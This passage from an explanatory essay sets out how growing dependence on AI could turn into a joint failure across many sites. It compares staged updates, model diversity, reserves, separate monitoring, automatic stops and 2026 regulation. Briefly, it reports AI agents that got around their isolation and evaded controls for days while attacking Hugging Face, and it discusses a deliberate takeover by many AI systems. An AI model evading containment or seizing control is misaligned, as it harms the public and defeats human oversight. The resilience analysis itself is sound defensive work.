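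A sudden failure after years of growing dependence has features of both types. It fits Kasirzadeh's definition of accumulative risk in that a trigger does fatal damage only because society is already fragile. But in her account, visible harms such as unemployment and unrest make society fragile. In Christiano's account, people fix the small failures and the systems mostly work well, so growing dependence can look like success. A government that watched only for mounting damage could miss the growing dependence.

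The accidental version is therefore best classed as an accumulative catastrophe, though it builds up with unusually little notice. The deliberate version builds up in the same way but ends more like a decisive catastrophe, except that many systems take control instead of one. The two versions can also reinforce each other. Bales points out that AI systems would not need to be as capable to seize power if society were already in crisis.

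### Which conditions does AI meet today?

In February 2023, Christiano said that if every existing system trained with deep learning, the method behind today's AI, turned against people at the same time, "we'd probably be OK". People depend on AI more now, and companies let AI agents do far more without supervision. His answer still seems right for late 2026, but more clearly for some of the four conditions than for others.

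| Condition | Does present AI use meet it? |
|---|---|
| The outage outlasts reserves | No, judging by known outages |
| Repair depends on what has failed | Partly |
| Harm continues while the system runs | Probably in some places, on an unknown scale |
| Something prevents recovery | No, though AI agents have evaded controls for days |

Anthropic's part of the joint outage on 3 September was over the same morning. Most shops, pharmacies and fuel depots have reserves that would last much longer than even Microsoft's outage in November. Morningstar DBRS estimated insured losses from that outage at $300 million to $500 million, according to Financial Express. The total cost was probably much higher, but losses that companies can earn back aren't a catastrophe in the sense used here.

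Repair depends only partly on AI. Engineers at AI companies use their own models for much of their programming, and repair staff at other companies increasingly use AI too. Losing the models would slow them down, but most of these people learned their trade without AI. That protection will shrink as they retire or get out of practice, even if the models never become less reliable.

Nothing has yet prevented recovery from an AI failure. OpenAI was able to contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face once it had identified them. The agents had got around their isolation, which shows that AI systems can interfere with people's controls, but they could still be switched off.

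Present AI use comes closest to meeting the condition of continuing harm. Different models give the same wrong answers and overlook one another's mistakes, and millions of people act on those answers every day. An error that slightly worsens medical advice or leaves the same weakness in many pieces of software could already be widespread. Nobody knows how much harm such errors do, or whether any of it is accumulating beyond what a later correction could undo.

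## What keeps backstops from running out together?

Backstops run out together when too many sites need them at once or when they have the same fault as the systems they protect. Staging updates and using different models at different sites limit how many sites fail together. The other measures enlarge the backstops, separate them from those systems, or reduce the work they have to do.

| Measure | What it mainly protects | Main cost |
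|---|---|---|
| Staged updates | Backups and repair teams | Slower security fixes |
| Different models and data | Backups | Extra buying, testing and training |
| Spare staff, stocks and drills | Human fallback | Capacity that is often idle |
| Separate monitoring | Monitoring | Extra equipment and checking |
| Limits on speed and load | Human fallback and repair teams | Delayed work |
| Emergency plans | Shared emergency capacity | Staff time and less freedom to improvise |

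### Releasing updates in stages

Suppose a vendor supplies prescription assistants to 1,000 hospitals, including the region's twenty. It sends an update to 1% of the hospitals, waits a day, extends it to 10%, waits another day, and sends it to the rest. If the update crashes every assistant that receives it, ten hospitals lose theirs and the vendor stops the rollout.

A less obvious fault may spread further. Suppose each hospital with the update has a 5% chance per day of noticing and reporting the fault. The ten hospitals have a 40% chance of catching it on the first day. If they don't, the 100 hospitals that have the update on the second day will almost certainly catch it. Only about one such fault in 280 reaches all 1,000 hospitals. If the first stage lasts five days instead of one, the chance of catching the fault there rises from 40% to 92%.

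The vendor should also spread the early hospitals across the country. At the 10% stage, about two of the region's twenty hospitals would then have the update, and the four repair teams could deal with both on the same day if it failed. If the vendor went region by region instead, all twenty could be among its first 100.

After a faulty detection rule crashed customers' computers in July 2024, CrowdStrike began releasing its rules in stages. Each new rule now goes to a small group first and then to wider groups, and the company waits at each stage to check for crashes and false alarms. Customers can also choose when and where to install the rules. The faulty rule crashed computers almost immediately, so even a short wait would probably have prevented most of the damage.

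Settings and data need the same treatment as programs. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, had two large outages in late 2025 after changing settings across its whole network almost instantly. InfoQ (2026) reports that the 18 November outage disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes, and the 5 December outage affected roughly 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare has since built a system that releases such changes gradually and reverses them automatically if it detects trouble. The company believes its new measures would have prevented both outages, which is plausible, though it is assessing its own work.

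### When the fault waits for a trigger

Staging works only if the fault appears during the early stages. On 29 May 2025, Google added a feature to the software that checks whether customers' requests are within their permitted limits. It released the feature region by region and saw no problem, because the faulty code ran only after a particular kind of policy change. On 12 June such a change arrived, with some fields accidentally left blank. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the software crashed in every region.

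Google's full report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), says that engineers identified the cause within ten minutes. The new feature had come with an off switch, which they finished applying everywhere about 40 minutes after the outage began. The switch didn't prevent the joint failure but probably made it much shorter.

Google now plans to spread such data gradually too, with time to check it along the way. It also plans to keep new features in critical programs switched off by default. Engineers can then turn a feature on one region at a time, which tests the new code before everyone depends on it.

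A vendor can't stagger every trigger, though. A leap day comes to all hospitals at once, and Microsoft's July 2026 defect caused no trouble until traffic changed in November. Keeping some hospitals on the previous version for several months would partly help. They would avoid any fault that is only in the new version, but they would wait longer for improvements, and the vendor would have to maintain two versions.

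### Security fixes can't always wait

A patch, an update that closes a security flaw, is harder to roll out in stages. Hospitals that don't have it yet are all open to the same attack, and attackers can study the patch to find the flaw.

Suppose a patch has a 0.2% chance of disabling every hospital that installs it. A staged release would catch the problem but leave most hospitals unprotected for five days. If attackers have a 1% chance per day of striking all the unpatched hospitals, staging carries a risk of about 5%, so patching everyone at once is safer. If the daily chance of an attack is 0.01%, staging carries a risk of about 0.05% and is the safer choice. This assumes that an attack and a faulty patch would do equal harm. In practice, the vendor would have to guess most of these numbers.

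AI is making the choice more common. Microsoft's monthly security release fixed about 200 flaws in June 2026 and more than 1,200 in November, according to TechRadar's *'You do increase the risk of something going wrong'*. Silverman reports in *Microsoft President Warns of More Tech Outages in Coming Months* that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, urged people to install patches promptly but accepted that rushing raises the risk of failures.

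Microsoft is also under pressure to patch faster. In a memo quoted in Mint's *What is ‘Code Red’ declared by Microsoft after historic Outlook, Teams outage*, the executive Jason Henderson wrote that one urgent fix had taken five to six days to reach every part of the world. He wants fixes for the most urgent security problems to be released safely worldwide within an hour of detection.

Even with only an hour, a vendor can release an update to 1% of customers for a few minutes, then to 10% for a few more. That is long enough to notice crashes but probably not a wrong dose. Cloudflare sends some changes to customers of its free service first and moves more slowly with critical customers. That order is sensible for ordinary updates, but with security patches it would leave the most critical customers exposed longest. A vendor can sometimes avoid choosing between a fast rollout and a slow one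 by switching off the vulnerable feature until it has tested the patch.

### Measuring diversity by joint failures

Suppose the region's hospitals split evenly between two models, and each model fails once, at different times. Each failure affects ten hospitals. The four repair teams restore four on the first day, four on the second and two on the third, which totals 18 site-days. The two failures together total 36 site-days, compared with 60 if all twenty hospitals are affected at once. Serious harm after the two-day reserves run out falls from 24 site-days to 4.

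These gains depend on the models having different faults. If the two models share half their faults, the average loss is 48 site-days, so the region gets only half the benefit. Counting suppliers would not show this difference, because there are two in either case.

A better test is to give both assistants the same difficult prescriptions, with known answers, and compare how many both get wrong with the number expected by chance. Suppose each is wrong on 65 of 1,000 prescriptions. By chance, both would be wrong on about four. If both are wrong on 30, the backup fails alongside the main assistant about seven times as often as its error rate suggests.

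Tieman and Markou use a stricter measure, dividing the number of times both models give the same wrong answer by the number of times at least one is wrong. If the models' answers match in all 30 joint errors in the example, the result is 30/100, or 0.30. Tieman and Markou then correct for chance, using other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is. They ask each question five times, because a model may answer differently the next time. This measure is useful if the hospital lets several assistants vote, but a hospital with a single backup should count every joint failure, because two different wrong answers can both hurt the patient.

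Before testing, the hospital can list what the two products share. Ghanem suggests six things to compare:

- training data
- the model's ancestry, such as a common base model
- training methods and vendor
- tools and instructions
- the method of checking answers
- the standard that the answers are checked against

He says choosing another vendor changes the training methods but only part of the ancestry, and the two vendors' models usually still share much of their training data.

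Diversity costs money even when nothing fails, because staff have to learn two products and somebody has to repeat the tests when either changes. The second product may also be less accurate. Each hospital has good reason to buy the best product and leave its neighbours to buy the other, so a region that wants an even split probably needs to buy the systems jointly or pay some hospitals to take the second product.

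### Spare people and stocks, and who pays for them

Reserves help regardless of what caused the failure. In the earlier example, hospitals with enough slack to manage without the assistants for five days avoided all the serious harm, even when twenty hospitals lost them at once. The hospitals didn't need to know whether the cause was a bad update, a power cut or an attack.

Reserves are hard to justify because they look wasteful in an ordinary year. Suppose keeping a spare pharmacist costs a hospital $100,000 a year. On average, the pharmacist prevents $60,000 of harm at that hospital and $80,000 at neighbouring hospitals, which face less competition for agency staff. The region gains $40,000, but the hospital loses $40,000, so it doesn't hire the pharmacist.

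Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* makes the same argument about AI in general. The benefits of standby capacity are spread across society, but whoever provides it bears the cost, so everyone has an incentive to leave it to somebody else. The region could pay hospitals to keep reserves or require all of them to do so. It could also charge AI vendors according to how many hospitals depend on each model, since a widely used model creates a greater need for reserves.

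Reserve staff cost less if they normally do useful work that can be interrupted. For example, pharmacists who teach or audit old records could return to the wards in an emergency. Microsoft similarly found extra capacity after its November outage by declaring a "code red". A computer scientist quoted in *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means* (Castro, 2026) says this means a company freezes unrelated engineering projects and puts all available teams on the problem. This approach costs little beforehand, but it works only if the people have the right skills and can stop what they are doing.

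### Practising without the system

A hospital can keep those skills fresh by switching its assistant off for one morning a month. A month has about 21 working days, so each of the twenty hospitals can have a different day. Each needs a fourth pharmacist on its morning, and the agency can send the same person to all of them in turn.

These mornings would test how well each hospital works manually, but not how the hospitals compete for help. Switching off all twenty assistants at once would test that too, but it would endanger patients. The region could instead keep the assistants running while managers act out a joint failure by telephone, in which the agency can promise each pharmacist to only one hospital.

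Cloudflare has practised repairs this way. Its engineers use the company's own products to reach its systems, so a network-wide outage could lock them out. Only a handful of people used to have emergency access, and their tools were limited. Cloudflare created backup ways into 18 important services and held a drill for more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026. The company does not report how much faster the engineers became.

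Microsoft's November outage suggests that drills should cover communication as well as repair. According to an internal memo described by Mint, engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats and struggled to keep track of one another's theories and decisions. The chats were on Teams, which was itself affected by the outage. Microsoft now plans to use AI agents to help engineers diagnose failures. That may well speed up repairs, but the engineers will also need to practise without the agents.

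### Keeping the monitor separate

Google's outage in June 2025 also disabled the system that tells customers about outages, so the company took about an hour to post its first report. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google's computers and lost that too, so they had no warning and couldn't tell how badly their businesses were affected.

A monitor should therefore have its own power, network and computers. The simplest useful one receives a signal from the main system every minute and telephones somebody if the signal stops. It is cheap because it needs little computing. Such an alarm would have helped FirstEnergy's operators in 2003, who took silence to mean that nothing was wrong.

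Monitoring for wrong answers takes more work, because the monitor also needs its own data and judgement. One method is to send the assistant test prescriptions for which pharmacists have already established the correct answers. If a fault affects one prescription in 100, a random set of 300 tests has about a 95% chance of revealing it. If it affects one in 10,000, the chance is only 3%, so this method usually misses rare faults. Vendors must not see the tests in advance, or they could fix those cases and leave similar ones broken.

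Pharmacists can look for rarer faults by fully checking a random 5% of real prescriptions before they see the assistant's opinion. At 60 prescriptions an hour, that is three checks an hour, which take one pharmacist 12 minutes. Suppose the assistant misses a dangerous error in one prescription in 1,000. One hospital would find such an error in its sample about once every two weeks. If all twenty hospitals sent their results to the regional office, the office would learn of more than one a day.

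The office should compare that total with a fixed figure, such as the rate pharmacists found before the region adopted AI. The alarm can then go off even if every hospital drifts together. The checks also give pharmacists regular practice, so the same 12 minutes support both monitoring and human fallback. But the checks can't reveal a danger that pharmacists don't know about.

### Automatic stops

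An automatic stop gives people time to think when events move too fast for them. American stock exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, except near the end of the day. If the fall reaches 20%, they close until the next day. They paused trading four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic, and trading resumed each time. It is hard to tell how much the pauses helped, because we can't know what would have happened without them.

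A badly designed stop can make a fall worse. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four days, and regulators withdrew the rule. Many observers thought it had encouraged investors to sell quickly, before a stop could prevent them from selling.

An automatic stop for AI assistants could switch off all twenty at once, so a milder limit may be safer, such as holding only unusually high doses until a pharmacist confirms them. Most prescriptions would go through normally, and the pharmacists would have time to check the ones most likely to kill a patient.

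Designers should also limit how much an automatic check can switch off. enikos.gr's *Microsoft* reports an outside lecturer's explanation that a faulty health check may remove working servers, which overloads the rest. He offered this as a possible reading of Microsoft's early statements about the November outage, but the company later blamed a different defect. Health checks can still fail this way, and a simple remedy is for the check to call an engineer once it has removed, say, a tenth of the servers.

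### Doing less so that essential work continues

Load shedding means dropping less important work to protect the rest. Electricity companies do it by cutting off some customers before the whole grid fails. Investigators concluded that doing so around Cleveland and Akron could have prevented the wider blackout of 2003.

The pharmacists in the earlier example can do the same. Without the assistant, three of them can check 45 prescriptions an hour, but 60 arrive. If 20 of those are routine repeats that can safely wait until evening, only 40 need checking straight away, and the urgent backlog doesn't grow. After eight hours, though, 160 routine prescriptions are waiting, so this works for a day but not for a week. The hospital also needs to decide beforehand what can wait, because a tired pharmacist may judge badly during an emergency.

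Shedding load also helps during recovery. When Google's software restarted in its largest regions, so many copies requested data at once that they overloaded the database. Engineers slowed the restarts and moved some traffic, and full recovery in one region took up to two hours and 40 minutes. Google plans to make programs wait a random time before retrying, and longer after each failure, so that they don't all return together. Weise's *Inside Microsoft’s rush to get back online after a Global Outage* reports that Microsoft executives debated switching off other services for the same reason in November. The company restored service gradually, which took longer but reduced the risk of a second collapse.

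Designers also have to decide what happens when a safety check stops working. Google wants its usage check to "fail open", so that requests go through unchecked. This is reasonable for a check on usage limits, but a prescription check that fails open lets dangerous doses through, and one that fails closed stops patients from getting their medicines. Before choosing between the two, Cloudflare tries the last settings that worked. An AI vendor could similarly keep the previous version of its model ready, though it would have to pay for the extra computers and confirm that the old version doesn't have the same fault.

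### Plans that other organisations can see

RAND found no common framework for responding when people lose control of an AI system. Mengesha argues that leading AI developers' safety policies specify what a company will do when its model reaches a dangerous level of ability, but contain little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would act together after a failure.

He proposes a public "Scenario Response Registry". An authority would describe possible emergencies, and each organisation would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and which resources it would use. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. Organisations with good plans might get easier access to public contracts or computing, and those that failed to act as promised could forfeit a deposit.

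The twenty hospitals' plans all count on the same three agency pharmacists. No single plan shows this, but someone who read them side by side would notice it.

Other fields already do parts of this. Mengesha points to international health rules that require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time, and to the shared scale that nuclear authorities use to describe an accident's severity. The registry itself is untested. Companies may resist it because a public commitment leaves them less room to bargain or change course. People would also soon stop trusting a threshold that causes too many false alarms.

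### Legal duties in 2026

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, goes furthest in addressing dependence on suppliers. Firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and make it available to regulators. Before signing a contract for an important service, they must consider whether it would make them too dependent on one supplier. They also need a tested plan for leaving that supplier. All but the smallest firms must test the systems behind important services at least once a year. European authorities can directly oversee suppliers they designate as critical to the financial system.

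A rented AI model would generally count as a technology service under these rules. But an exit plan that works for one bank may fail if every bank uses it. If a hundred banks all plan to move to the same second cloud company, it may not have room for them all in the same week. Regulators can use the registers to spot this if they compare the banks' plans and look beyond the direct suppliers to the models those suppliers rely on.

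Hospitals have no equally detailed duties under EU law. The NIS2 directive, a broader cybersecurity law, covers many of them and requires backups, plans for working through a crisis, and attention to suppliers' security. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, but those duties don't ensure that a hospital using one of these models can manage without it.

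### Prevention or response?

The case for putting prevention first is strongest for failures nobody could recover from. Spare pharmacists, for example, would not help if an AI system had taken control of the hospitals and the power supply. Prevention also protects every backstop at once, because a prevented failure uses up no staff, stocks or repair teams. Spending on response might also make developers less careful if they expect others to deal with the consequences.

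Mengesha accepts that prevention deserves priority for existential risks, but argues that the next dollar would do more good elsewhere, because developers and regulators already concentrate on prevention and even very reliable prevention sometimes fails. If each of 100 independent dangers has a 99% chance of being prevented, the chance of preventing all of them is about 37%.

Suppose a region has a 2% chance each year of a joint failure that would cost $1 billion, an expected annual loss of $20 million. For the same price, it can either reduce the chance of failure by a tenth, which saves $2 million a year on average, or halve the damage with drills and reserves, which saves $10 million. If nothing could reduce the damage once the failure had begun, the money should go to prevention. The better investment therefore depends on how much prevention is already in place and whether anyone could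 still respond after a failure begins. A region may need to put reserves first for a prescription outage, while AI developers may need to put prevention first for a takeover.
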